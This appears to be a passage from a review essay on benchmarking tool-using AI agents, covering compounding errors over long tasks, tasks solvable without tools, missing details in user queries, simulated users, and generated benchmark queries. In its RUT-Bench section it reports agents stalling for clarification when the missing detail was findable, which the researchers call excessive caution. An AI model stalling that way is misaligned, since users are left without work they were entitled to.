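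One-call tasks may not show much about recovery from errors either. If scoring stops after the first call, the agent never receives an error message and cannot try again. Step-by-step scoring has the same limitation on tasks of any length, because the agent always continues from a correct history.

### The chain model

In the simplest model of a longer task, the agent has the same probability *p* of getting each step right, whatever happened earlier, and a single wrong step makes the task fail. The agent then completes a task of *m* steps with probability *pᵐ*.

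Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculate the length *H* at which an agent's success rate falls to a given level *s*. Solving *pᴴ* = *s* for *H* gives *H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*). The last column of the table uses this formula with *s* set to 50%.

| Chance of getting each step right | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | Steps at which success drops below 50% |
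|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 66% | 43% | 7 |
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 81% | 66% | 14 |
| 99% | 99% | 98% | 96% | 92% | 69 |

Sinha and colleagues use the formula to argue that short tests can hide progress. An improvement from 95% to 99% looks minor on one-step tasks, but it lets an agent complete tasks about five times as long.

Short tests can hide the effect of wording in the same way. Suppose naming the tools in the query raises an agent's chance of getting each step right from 90% to 99%. The agent's score then rises by 9 points on one-call tasks and by 49 points on eight-call tasks. Explicit wording could look almost harmless in a benchmark of short tasks but matter a great deal in longer ones.

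*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applied the same idea to time instead of calls. The research organisation METR had tested agents on 170 tasks, many of them in software engineering, and measured how long each task takes a person. Ord found that a constant chance of failure for each minute of human work fits the results roughly as well as METR's own curve, which has an extra parameter.

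Under Ord's model, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% success rate on tasks that take people 59 minutes, so it should succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which is close, given how noisy the data are.

### Recovery and compounding mistakes

The chain model assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step, and that the agent never corrects an error. Agents can do better than the model predicts if they recover from errors, or worse if one mistake makes the next more likely.

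Suppose an agent gets 90% of steps right on the first attempt, notices half of its errors, and succeeds on 90% of its retries. Retrying raises its chance of getting each step right from 90% to 94.5%, and its chance of completing eight steps from 43% to 64%.

*ClawGym* (2026) compares a strong and a weak agent on a batch file-processing task. When the software rejected the stronger agent's cleanup command, the agent reset the relevant file, ran the processing again, and checked that both batches appeared without duplicates. The weaker agent kept running into missing files and never produced a complete working program. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) similarly reports that newer models were markedly better than older ones at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating failed actions.

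Sinha and colleagues studied compounding mistakes with a task that involves no planning. They gave models a dictionary that assigns a whole number to each five-letter word in it. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

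The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors a history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. They counted a step as correct if the model added the right number to whatever total it had, so carrying forward a wrong total doesn't explain the drop. Accuracy also fell somewhat when the history had no errors, so the length of the conversation was part of the problem.

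Models that reason before answering were largely unaffected by earlier errors. In a version with many additions in a single turn, GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 432. These 2025 numbers are out of date, but they show that an agent can fail a long task for reasons unrelated to planning.

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested the chain model on tool calls that depend on each other. The agent follows a hidden chain of nodes and can find the next node only by inspecting the current one. The table shows how often four of the nine models reached the end. The last column gives the chain model's prediction for 16 hops, which is the square of the eight-hop result.

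| Model | 2 hops | 4 hops | 8 hops | 16 hops | 16 hops, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% | 45% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% | 45% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% | 4% |

Three of the four models in the table did worse on 16 hops than the chain model predicts. The samples are small, since every rate is a multiple of one-fifteenth, and one model that isn't in the table did better on 16 hops than on four hops. Still, Qwen2.5-72B's drop from 87% to 13% is hard to attribute to chance.

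A curve with a constant failure rate fitted better than the two alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task across Mittal's four task types. Yet in the longer runs, the share of correct steps fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. Agents usually made their first error about a third of the way through and rarely recovered, so many of the later errors could be consequences of the first, and new mistakes may not have become more frequent.

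A mixture of easy and hard tasks can also look like recovery. Suppose an agent gets every step right on half the tasks and 80% of steps right on the other half. It gets 90% of steps right overall, so the chain model predicts that it will complete 43% of eight-step tasks. It completes 58% of them without correcting any errors.

In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proved that this problem affects METR's data. Previous analyses, including one by Ord, had concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Zhao showed that the curve of success against task length can't establish this, because a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates can produce the same curve.

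Running each task more than once helps to separate the explanations. If every eight-step task had a 58% chance of success, two runs would both succeed 34% of the time. In the mixture above, they would both succeed 51% of the time, because the agent completes the easy tasks on every run. Using METR's repeated runs, Zhao found no model whose results clearly supported a falling failure rate. For five frontier models in the older of two data releases, the results counted against a falling rate, although this depends on assumptions that can't be tested with the data.

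### Short tasks and long workflows in GTA-2

GTA-2 combines the short tasks from the original GTA with long workflows, in which the agent has to produce a finished piece of work in an area such as data analysis, teaching, planning, design or marketing. Wang and colleagues report that the top models achieved only 14.39% success on the workflows, while frontier models scored below 50% on the short tasks. (With other software and scoring, some agents have done better than 50% on the short tasks.)

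According to Wang and colleagues, people built the original short tasks by hand. The workflow tasks come from two main sources and went through a rewriting process with a "human in the loop", which usually means that software does some of the work and people check or correct it. The workflow queries may therefore not be human-written in the same sense as the original 229, even though Wang and colleagues describe GTA-2 as using real user queries.

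Wang and colleagues score a workflow by breaking its objective into sub-goals that they can check separately. They judge the finished work instead of comparing the agent's calls with a reference chain. This lets them test commercial products such as Manus, for which they may have only the final output.

Task length alone could produce a gap as large as the one between 50% and 14%. The reference chains for the short tasks average 2.4 calls, so under the chain model, an agent that completes half of these tasks gets about 75% of calls right. At that rate, it would complete 14% of tasks that need just under seven calls.

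The scoring could produce the same gap. Suppose a workflow has five sub-goals and an agent meets each one 68% of the time, independently of the others. The agent scores 15% if success requires meeting all five, but 68% if the score is the average share of sub-goals met. Most of the short tasks have only one answer to get right.

An open-ended task, such as writing a marketing plan, also has no single correct answer. An agent can succeed in more ways, but it must satisfy more requirements, some of which the user may not have stated. It could plan its tool calls well and still write a poor marketing plan for the business.

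The software around the model also affects the result. Wang and colleagues found that agent frameworks such as Manus and OpenClaw substantially improved workflow completion and that feedback based on the sub-goals also helped, though neither makes the tasks shorter. Their published example configuration stops an agent after ten turns. If they used the same limit for the main results, some agents may have run out of turns before they finished.

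*TTHE* (2026) measured how much the software around the model can affect scores on 30 office workflows, in which an agent reads mail, looks up contacts and updates support tickets. An automatic process rewrote the agent's instructions and skills while the model stayed the same. The average score rose from 48.9% to 69.4%. The researchers had chosen tasks on which the original agent did badly, so the improvement would probably be smaller on a wider selection.

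We therefore can't tell from the GTA-2 results how much of the gap is due to length. Measuring that would require versions of the same workflow at several lengths, with the same software and the same rule for scoring each sub-goal. Zhao reaches a similar conclusion about METR's tasks, because METR never observes the same task at more than one length.

### Length and dependence

A task can require many tool calls but little planning. Suppose a user asks for the current temperature in eight named cities. The agent calls one weather tool eight times, and the query supplies every argument. The calls are independent, meaning that none uses another's result, so the agent can make them in any order.

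GTA's vitamin C task takes about half as many calls but more planning. The agent has to recognise the orange in the photo, then look up how much vitamin C oranges contain, then calculate the answer. These three calls are the longest series in which each call depends on the one before. The fourth call, which looks up the woman's recommended intake, can come at any time before the calculation.

Even so, the weather task could have the lower score. An agent that gets each call right 90% of the time would get all eight temperatures right 43% of the time and complete the four-call vitamin C task 66% of the time. A researcher who treated the score as a measure of planning would conclude that the weather task needs more planning.

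Errors also do more damage when later steps depend on earlier ones. If the agent gets the temperature in Lima wrong, the other seven answers are still correct. If it mistakes the orange for a grapefruit, it will look up the wrong fruit and calculate the wrong amount, even if it carries out both steps perfectly.

Some long benchmark tasks consist entirely of independent calls, including the paired tasks in TRAJECT-Bench. But tasks with dependent calls don't necessarily require much planning either. In Mittal's tool-calling task, each hop depends on the one before, but the agent repeats the same step of inspecting a node and going where it points. Keeping the running total in Sinha and colleagues' experiment is just as repetitive. Planning is harder when the steps use different tools and the agent has to work out which result it needs next.

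### Tasks that agents can solve without tools

A task with a long reference chain measures little of an agent's ability to use tools if the agent can answer without them. Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, tested this on two small open agents, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, which write code to crop images or do calculations while they reason. In one example, an agent was asked what a glove in a photo was made of. It wrote code that only reloaded and displayed the same photo, then answered. A model without tools answered correctly on its first try.

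The researchers ran two agents, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, normally and then again with an instruction not to write code. They also trained a third model on similar data with all the tool calls removed. The tests covered photos, text in images, charts and mathematics. Of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, 93.2% could also be solved by the same agent without tools or by the third model. For Thyme, the share was 96.0%.

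Guo and colleagues also compared each agent's results with and without tools, using only the problems on which the agent had called a tool when it had access to them.

| Result | DeepEyesV2 | Thyme |
|---|---|---|
| Right with and without tools | 52.3% | 71.3% |
| Wrong with and without tools | 29.0% | 20.3% |
| Right only with tools | 9.3% | 4.5% |
| Right only without tools | 9.4% | 4.0% |

On average, the tools corrected about as many answers as they spoiled, but they helped on some tests. Without tools, DeepEyesV2's score fell from 41.5% to 33.1% on TreeBench, a test of understanding photos, and from 88.1% to 83.3% on a test of reading charts.

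The overlap figures of 93.2% and 96.0% also slightly overstate how well the tool-free settings did, because a problem counted if either of two models solved it. But an agent rarely solves exactly the same problems in two runs, so chance may explain some of the problems it solved only with tools.

These results may not apply to other tools. A model can often read a chart or do a calculation without a tool, but it can't work out today's exchange rate by reasoning. The tests also covered only two agents, both much weaker than the best current ones.

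The problem may still affect GTA, because many newer models can look at a photo directly instead of relying on tools to describe it. If the software gives them the image, they can recognise the mapo tofu and need only the search. For the helmet task, a model could count the people and the helmets and work out the percentage without calling any tools. End-to-end scoring of the final answer would count this as a success.

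### What benchmark authors should report

Benchmark authors should give the number of calls in each task's shortest known solution and show which calls depend on the results of others. They should also report how many tasks agents can solve with the tools switched off. *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* includes a related check in its synthetic benchmark, which has one group of requests that need no tools and another that need only computation, for which tools are optional.

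The table gives these details for the weather example and three GTA tasks. The last column applies to a model that can see photos and do simple arithmetic.

| Task | Calls | Longest series of dependent calls | Calls the model still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperatures in eight cities | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Cost of graphics cards for the men in a photo | 3 | 2 | 1, to find the price |
| Pork mince for the dish in a photo | 2 | 2 | 1, to find the recipe |
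| Grams of fruit for a day's vitamin C | 4 | 3 | 0 to 2, depending on what it remembers |

The vitamin C task has the longest series of dependent calls, but it may be the easiest to solve without tools, because the query doesn't name a source and a model may remember both nutritional figures. Models also differ in how many calls they need, so authors should repeat the test without tools for each model they rank. They should run it several times, since one lucky guess could make a necessary tool look optional.

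## Missing information and the habits of real users

The third premise of the argument against AI-generated queries is that real users seldom name the tools or the steps. Wang and colleagues assumed this when they built GTA. Users also leave out facts that the agent needs. A benchmark that copies both habits can produce low scores that have little to do with planning.

### A hidden plan and a missing fact

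The pork-mince query doesn't state the plan, but with its photo it supplies every fact the agent can't find for itself. Without the photo, the query would be underspecified. The agent would know to look for a recipe, but not for which dish, and naming the search tool in the query wouldn't help.

An agent can infer an unstated plan from the goal and the tool descriptions, but how it should handle a missing fact depends on who or what can supply it.

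| Where the fact is | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in the conversation | After asking for flights to Lisbon, the user asks for "hotels there" | Carry the city over |
| In a tool or file | The user wants to return their last order but doesn't give its number | Look up the number |
| In common usage | The user asks for the temperature in Paris without naming the country | Assume France |
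| Only in the user's head | The user wants a restaurant table on Friday but doesn't give a time | Ask |
| Out of everyone's reach | The user has lost a code that the airline requires | Explain that it can't continue |

The second row overlaps with planning because, if a tool can supply the order number, looking it up is another implicit call, like checking showtimes before booking a film ticket. In the last two rows, the agent is right to ask a question or decline, but a benchmark that scores only completed tasks will mark it wrong.

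### Deleting facts from complete queries

In *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models*, Treviño, Contant and colleagues (2025) removed facts from queries without changing the plan. They started with 575 complete queries, which GPT-4o had written to fit chosen tools and people had checked, and deleted details that the tools needed as arguments. For example, "What is the weather in Pittsburgh?" became "What is the weather?", which points to the weather tool just as clearly but doesn't give a place. This produced 599 incomplete queries, because some of the originals had more than one detail to delete.

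In another condition, the models could ask a person questions in the same way as they called tools. The table shows how often four of the six models solved the task, as judged by GPT-4o. The last column shows how often they recognised that an incomplete query might not contain enough information when the researchers asked them directly and no person was available to help.

| Model | Complete query | Incomplete query | Incomplete, with a person to ask | Recognised the gap |
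|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68% | 36% | 61% | 18% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67% | 31% | 61% | 42% |
| Qwen 72B | 54% | 40% | 48% | 8% |
| Llama 405B | 53% | 25% | 53% | 11% |

GPT-4o lost 32 points when facts were missing and recovered 25 of them when it could ask a person. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recovered 30 of 36, and Llama 405B recovered everything it had lost. Most of the drop therefore came from the missing facts, and the models could usually complete the plan once they had them. Qwen recovered less, perhaps because it asked the person on only 29% of the incomplete queries, compared with about 60% for GPT-4o and Claude. The person's help made little difference when a necessary tool was missing instead of a fact.

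The models also solved many incomplete queries by guessing. On 33% of them, GPT-4o judged that it had enough information and then passed. One query was about how "the stock" was performing today, with no company named. Treviño and colleagues explain that a model may reasonably take this to mean the S&P 500, the best-known index of American shares. The judge received the user's query, the tool results and the reply. If that query was the shortened one, the judge had no record of which company the original had named, so a plausible guess could pass. A user who wanted one company's share price would not get it from an answer about the S&P 500.

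Recognising missing information and solving the task were separate abilities. Claude noticed missing facts more than twice as often as GPT-4o but solved slightly fewer of the incomplete queries. All of these models are now old, so the figures are mainly useful for illustrating this distinction.

### Seven versions of the same task

RUT-Bench, published in June 2026, tests newer models in simulated systems such as online shops and hospital records. It has 234 tasks, each in seven versions. In the ideal version, the user is clear and cooperative. A language model rewrote this version in six ways, each adding one kind of trouble without changing the task or the correct outcome. The table shows the success rates of the three models with the best overall scores.

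| Version | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 44.0% | 44.9% | 44.4% |
| Interruptions and side requests | 41.5% | 37.2% | 41.5% |
| Contradictory demands | 40.2% | 35.5% | 32.1% |
| Irrelevant information | 38.5% | 37.6% | 35.9% |
| Impatience or hostility | 37.2% | 38.9% | 39.7% |
| References to options that don't exist | 35.5% | 32.1% | 30.3% |
| Missing details | 24.8% | 28.6% | 24.8% |

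Missing details reduce task completion by far the most. With them missing, GPT-5.4 completes 58 tasks (24.78%) instead of 103 (44.02%). When queries are rude, it completes 16 fewer tasks.

Even the ideal requests leave the plan partly unstated. The researchers told the language model that designed the tasks to keep tool names and internal ID numbers out of the user's request, and to prefer tasks in which the agent has to look something up before changing anything. The 19-point drop therefore measures the effect of missing facts on requests that already left the plan implicit. Difficulty with planning may help explain why even the best models fail more than half the time on the ideal versions. In a sample of four models, the most common failure was making calls in the wrong order, such as changing a record before looking it up. However, the researchers also counted a run as this kind of failure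 if the agent used a look-up tool that was equivalent to the expected one but not on the accepted list, so some of these plans may have been sound.

How much of the drop reflects poor inference depends on whether an agent could still recover the missing details. The rewriting instructions required the task to remain recoverable "through context or clarification". If an earlier message or a look-up contains the detail, a good agent can finish the task. If only the user knows it, the agent has to ask and get an answer. But the rewritten version also had to keep the same number of user messages as the ideal version, which leaves no spare message for an answer. If the test plays the messages in order, an agent that asks a sensible question gets no reply and fails.

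The researchers blame some failures on excessive caution, saying that agents waited for the user to clarify when they could have worked out the answer. That criticism is fair when the agent could have found the missing detail, but otherwise it was right to stop and ask. The drop from 44% to 25% shows that missing details are a serious problem for current agents, but without separate scores for the two kinds of detail, it doesn't show how often the agents are at fault.

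### How common difficult requests are

The researchers based their six types of problem on WildChat, a collection of logged conversations between people and ChatGPT. In a sample of 1,000 conversations, 22.6% had at least one of these problems.

RUT-Bench gives difficult requests much more weight than this, because six of its seven versions are altered. GPT-5.4's overall score is 37.3%. If we instead weight the ideal version at 77.4% and the average of the six altered versions at 22.6%, the score is about 42.3%, less than two points below its score on ideal requests. Even if every difficult conversation had been missing details, the score would be 39.7%.

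This estimate assumes that people talk to tool-using agents much as they talked to ChatGPT. They might be more careful when an agent is about to spend their money, or they might leave out more because they expect it to have access to their files. Either way, the 22.6% is not evidence for or against the third premise, because whether users name tools and steps does not determine how patient or clear they are.

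### Four tasks in one conversation

People also leave out facts because they have already mentioned them. To test how agents cope with this, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*, built WildToolBench, a set of 256 conversations with four tasks each. After the first task, the user's messages rely on earlier parts of the conversation. Some omit part of the necessary information, some refer back with a word such as "it", and others depend on a message several turns back. The missing facts are all in the conversation, so the agent can usually recover them by reading it carefully.

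The tasks come from patterns in a large collection of user logs, but a language model, not the users, wrote the first versions of the queries. It was given a scenario, a set of tools and real user questions as examples. Experts then chose the best candidates and rewrote them. They found the generated conversations too well organised. In one, the user asks about the weather in Beijing and then asks, in a full sentence, what the weather is like in Shanghai today. The experts changed the second question to "How about Shanghai?" The whole process took nine people a month.

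The best of the 57 models, Gemini 2.0 Thinking, completed all four tasks in 14.45% of the conversations, although it got 61% of the individual tasks right. Its accuracy on the four successive tasks was 78.13%, 63.67%, 51.95% and 50.39%. If success on each task were independent of the others, as in the chain model, it would complete all four in 0.7813 × 0.6367 × 0.5195 × 0.5039 = 13% of conversations, close to the actual result.

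The headline figure is therefore low largely because the model must get all four tasks right. Even if it had maintained its first-task accuracy of 78%, it would have completed only 37% of the conversations. The rest of the drop, from 37% to about 14%, occurs because the model is less accurate on later tasks. Some of that decline must come from the missing context, but the conversation also gets longer, and Yu and colleagues suggest that models tend to repeat the kind of response they gave before.

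WildToolBench also includes tasks where the right response is to ask a question. Each of the four task types in the table makes up a quarter of the benchmark.

| Model | One tool call | Several tool calls | Asking for a missing fact | Replying without tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking | 57% | 40% | 52% | 95% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60% | 44% | 42% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 42% | 39% | 78% |
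| GPT-5 | 46% | 34% | 32% | 84% |

Even the best model in the table failed to ask properly for missing information almost half the time. Models often called a tool when they should have asked. But tasks that need several tool calls were about as hard as those that need a question, so missing information can't fully explain the low scores.

GPT-5 completed 5.9% of the conversations, half as many as the older GPT-4o. Redundant tool calls made up 32% of GPT-5's errors. An agent that makes a redundant call may still give the user the right answer, so part of GPT-5's low score could reflect strict marking.

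The list of models is also dated, with the newest coming from the generation of GPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Grok 4. Yu and colleagues didn't test the three models that lead RUT-Bench (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) or anything newer, so the finding that no model exceeds 15% describes the models of 2025.

### Queries contributed by users

The experts who rewrote these messages and the people who wrote GTA's queries were all imitating users. Someone paid to write a query doesn't need the answer and may have read the tool list first. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to real requests, because it combines functions and prompts curated by experts with others contributed by users.

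The leaderboard reports the two parts separately, as "non-live" and "live" (the user-contributed part). *FunReason* (2025) gives both scores for two models trained to call tools. Its own model gets 87.0% on the non-live part and 80.3% on the live part, a gap of about 7 points. The other, Tool-N1-7B, gets 87.8% and 76.2%, a gap of about 12 points. A small model in *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) got 95.3% on simple Python calls in the non-live part and 76.5% on the live part, though the first figure leaves out the harder types of call.

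User-contributed queries thus seem harder, at least for these small models. But *STAR* (2026) points out that users contributed the function descriptions too, and that models may have seen the older, expert-curated part during training. A model could do worse on the live part because the functions are messier or unfamiliar, even if the queries name them just as plainly.

The contributors may not be typical users either. Someone who submits a function's documentation with a query is probably a developer, and a developer who knows the function has good reason to use its vocabulary. These queries also don't test whether agents can find facts elsewhere in a conversation. In a comparison of benchmarks, Yu and colleagues found no such hidden information in the leaderboard's first two versions, which cover the expert-curated and user-contributed queries. They found it in 15.7% of cases in the third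 version, which added conversations.

The leaderboard is therefore weak evidence for the third premise. A test in which users and experts each wrote queries for the same functions would be much better evidence.

### Simulated users and people

In tests with longer conversations, a second language model often plays the user. How much information it gives, and when, can change how hard the task is for the agent.

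For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 tasks from τ-bench, the test of customer-service agents. They compared these people with 31 simulators, each based on a different language model. The same agent, GPT-5.2, completed 63.6% of tasks with human customers and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. Most general-purpose simulators produced higher success rates than people did.

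The simulators tended to write longer messages than the people did and to give more details at the start. Short messages made up 29.0% of the people's turns but only 1.0% of GPT-4o's. In one illustration, a simulator opens with a full name, an email address, an order number and a date, while a typical customer just wants help with a return "under Sarah", so the agent has to find out which Sarah and which order. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators put agents in an "easy mode".

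Early disclosure is probably only part of the reason. The simulators were also more polite and less likely to blame the agent when something went wrong. Human participants can also make mistakes. If a participant misreads the instructions and orders the wrong item, the conversation will fail the automatic check, which compares the final database with the expected one, even if the agent does exactly what the participant asks. Participants judged the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that the check marked as failures. Some of the 14-point gap may therefore come from the participants or the check rather than from the agent's difficulty with incomplete requests.

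The four simulators built specifically to imitate users produced lower success rates than people did. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to trouble following the role-play instructions rather than to greater realism. Telling a simulator to act more like a person doesn't reliably make it more realistic. When they tried this with GPT-5 mini on 50 tasks, some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index.

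Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found a less consistent bias. They had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria do τ-bench's shopping tasks. Simulated users overstated agents' success on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones. Changing the model that played the user moved the success rate by up to nine points. The simulators were also a poorer substitute for some groups, especially speakers of Indian English and African American English. Subtracting the same few points from every simulated score would therefore be wrong for many tasks and users.

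Researchers can also make a simulator deliberately withhold information. The simulator in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* sends incomplete messages, goes off topic, acts impatient and requests services that don't exist, but it eventually supplies everything the agent needs to finish the task. Agents did significantly worse with it, and the drop can't come from information they had no way of getting.

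Participants in the τ-bench studies had an instruction sheet with the goal and the relevant details. Real customers may not know their order number or may not have decided what they want. Real sessions are better evidence of what users know and want. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used 351 of them in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*. In these sessions, people worked with agents to produce things such as web apps, games and designs. Users typically sent seven messages in the set of shorter sessions and 26 in the set of longer ones.

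One study treats it as a fault if a user simulator reveals requirements in its opening messages that the real user brought up later. To test whether existing methods for checking simulators detect such faults, the study deliberately introduced ten kinds. Each of three earlier sets of checks caught only five or six of the ten, though all three gave lower scores to simulators that revealed requirements too early. None of the six simulators the study then tested was the best on every measure.

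For another of the ten faults, which comes closer to revealing the plan, they instructed a simulated user to diagnose the agent's problems and suggest fixes, which the original user hadn't done. One of their measures compares how much of the important information in a conversation comes from the user and how much from the agent, in real and simulated sessions. They argue that a simulator that volunteers too many diagnoses or decisions makes the agent's task easier. This is much the same as the complaint about explicit queries, but it applies to the whole conversation instead of the first message.

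### How often users name tools or steps

There seems to be no published count of how often real users name tools or steps. The studies of users measure related habits, such as message length, politeness, missing details and late requirements. They show that people often say less than a simulator would, which makes the third premise plausible. But the length of a message doesn't determine whether it names tools or steps, since one as short as "google mapo tofu" names a tool and a long one may only describe a goal.

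Whether people list steps or name tools in their requests probably depends on the user. Some of the people Li and colleagues interviewed for API-Bank were willing to break a complicated request into single calls themselves. A programmer who tells an agent to run the tests and then commit the change has listed two steps in words any programmer would use. Someone planning a holiday may not know which tools the agent has. People may also learn to name tools as they discover what an agent does well and where it needs directions.

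A useful count would start with a random sample of real requests to tool-using agents and a record of the tools available for each. An annotator would list the calls each request needs and mark the ones its wording specifies, as Crouse and colleagues do for generated conversations. The annotator would also note whether the user gave the order of the steps, and whether any missing fact was available from the conversation or a tool. Results for developers and the general public should be separate, because an average might not describe either group.

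Such a count could also show that the most implicit benchmarks demand more planning than ordinary users do. If those users specified a third of the necessary calls, for example, scores on a benchmark whose queries specify none would understate what agents can do for them.

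## Generating implicit queries at scale

People can write queries that leave out the tools and the steps, as GTA's annotators mostly did, but they write them slowly. Language models are faster but tend to reveal the plan. Several newer benchmarks divide the work between people and models to try to produce more implicit queries.

### Why the number of tasks matters

GTA's main answer score, which covers 172 tasks, is an estimate of how a model would do on an unlimited supply of similar tasks. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* independent tasks right, the 95% margin of error on either side is about

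1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

GPT-4's score of 46.6% has a margin of error of 7.5 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 54%. GPT-4o's score, five points lower, falls inside that range. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks, and 1,000 tasks would bring it down to about 3 points.

Because both models attempted the same tasks, their scores can be compared more precisely than their separate margins of error suggest. Even so, if each answer were marked either right or wrong, a five-point gap would be distinguishable from chance only if the models got different results on no more than about 20 of the 172 tasks.

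The margin of error is wider when tasks resemble each other, and GTA's queries all derive from 15 exemplars. If the 172 tasks fell into 15 equal families, with a modest correlation of 0.1 between results in the same family, the margin would grow from 7.5 points to nearly 11. A thousand generated queries that all follow one pattern would have the same weakness.

A small set of tasks also covers fewer combinations of tools. GTA's 229 tasks could in principle cover all 91 possible pairs of its 14 tools, but 250 tools form 31,125 pairs.

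Published tasks can also leak into the training data for new models. If a model that would otherwise score 47% on GTA had memorised a tenth of the answers, it would score about 52%, a rise as large as the gap between the top two models. Researchers can replace leaked or outdated tasks, but they have to pay for new ones.

The time and money required depend heavily on whether experts do the work or it is automated. *LiveMCP-101* (Yin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) needed about 120 expert-hours just to revise the solution plans for 101 tasks, or 71 minutes per task. At that rate, 1,000 tasks would take almost 1,200 hours. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) generated 278 tasks automatically for $725, or about $2.60 each.

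### MCP-Bench: writing out the plan and then hiding it

Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *MCP-Bench*, tried to get implicit queries from a language model. (This is a different group from the one that built GTA.) They connected agents to 28 MCP servers with 250 tools, covering subjects such as finance, travel and medical research. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the tasks in a pipeline with five stages:

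1. The model looks for dependencies between tools. Some are natural, as when a search produces an ID that another tool needs. The model invents others for a scenario, for instance by letting one result decide which tool comes next.
2. It writes a detailed task around those dependencies, with every necessary value included.
3. A filter rates the task from 1 to 10 for solvability and for usefulness. A task needs at least 9 for the first and 5 for the second.
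4. The model rewrites the task as a conversational request without tool names or steps.
5. People inspect the tasks for realism and check that agents can carry them out.

The fourth stage is called fuzzing, but it is unrelated to fuzz testing in software. Wang and colleagues tell the model to leave out tools, platforms, lists and step-by-step instructions so that the request starts from the user's situation. In one example, an instruction to analyse the finances of Apple, Google and Microsoft becomes a question from someone rebalancing a portfolio who wonders which of the three looks strongest.

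This pipeline is still tools-first generation, but a detailed first draft does no harm if the rewriting removes the plan. Writing that draft first is also useful because it records what the task requires before the model makes the wording vaguer.

The filter for usefulness is weak, because a task can pass with a score in the 4–5 range, which the rating instructions define as limited practical value, "mostly academic exercise". Wang and colleagues also ask the model for maximum complexity and a massive number of tool calls, which pushes it towards requests that few people would make.

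The final benchmark has 104 tasks, of which 56 use one server, 30 use two and 18 use three. Each task also comes with ten irrelevant servers, which add more than 100 tools to the agent's list. The list therefore reveals much less about which tools the task needs than GTA's sample prompt, which lists exactly three. But MCP-Bench has fewer tasks than GTA, so it doesn't yet have the scale that is supposed to be the main advantage of generated queries.

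### What the fuzzed queries still reveal

The published samples contain no exact tool names such as "figlet", but many still list what to do. In one, a student is preparing a short presentation on ancient Egyptian chairs in New York's Metropolitan Museum. Several phrases in the query closely match tools on the museum and Wikipedia servers.

| Words in the query | Matching tool |
|---|---|
| "not even sure what they call that department" | list-departments |
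| "grab the article summary" | get_summary |
| "pull out the top five insights" | extract_key_facts |
| "boil down the 'Construction and materials' bit" | summarize_article_section |
| "a handful of related topics" | get_related_topics |

This query is mostly tool-explicit by the definitions used for the helmet query, and words such as "after that" and "finally" give much of the order of the calls. Some calls remain implicit, though. To find out what a chair is made of, the agent first has to search the collection for its ID, a step the student doesn't mention.

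Another sample lists the steps of a portfolio calculation: check the determinant of a matrix, get its eigenvalues, compute a condition number, choose between two kinds of inverse, and multiply by the expected returns. Although the tone is chatty, the user has supplied the plan. Wang and colleagues use a melanoma query as a main example. It names the ClinVar database and has six bullet points, although their instructions rule out lists.

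The camping queries come closer to the aim. One user asks for the three campgrounds in Yosemite with the best facilities, a weather forecast and driving times from San Jose. The agent has to find the park's campgrounds, check for closures and look up locations before comparing routes. The user still lists the sub-goals, but several take more than one tool call.

In a medical sample, the user asks for a Cockcroft-Gault estimate of a patient's kidney function, a CHA2DS2-VASc stroke score and fluids by the 4-2-1 rule. The first two requests practically name their tools. But a doctor would use the same terms without having seen a tool list, so a query can be both realistic and tool-explicit.

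### Good formatting and weak planning

Wang and colleagues tested 20 models, five of which are shown in the table. The second column shows the share of valid calls whose arguments match the tool's input schema. The next three show ratings by o4-mini, converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Correct format | Tool choice | Handling dependencies | Efficiency | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
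| GPT-5 | 99.3% | 0.767 | 0.649 | 0.339 | 0.749 |
| o3 | 99.9% | 0.724 | 0.592 | 0.359 | 0.715 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.8% | 0.689 | 0.541 | 0.328 | 0.681 |
| GPT-4o | 98.3% | 0.627 | 0.405 | 0.272 | 0.595 |
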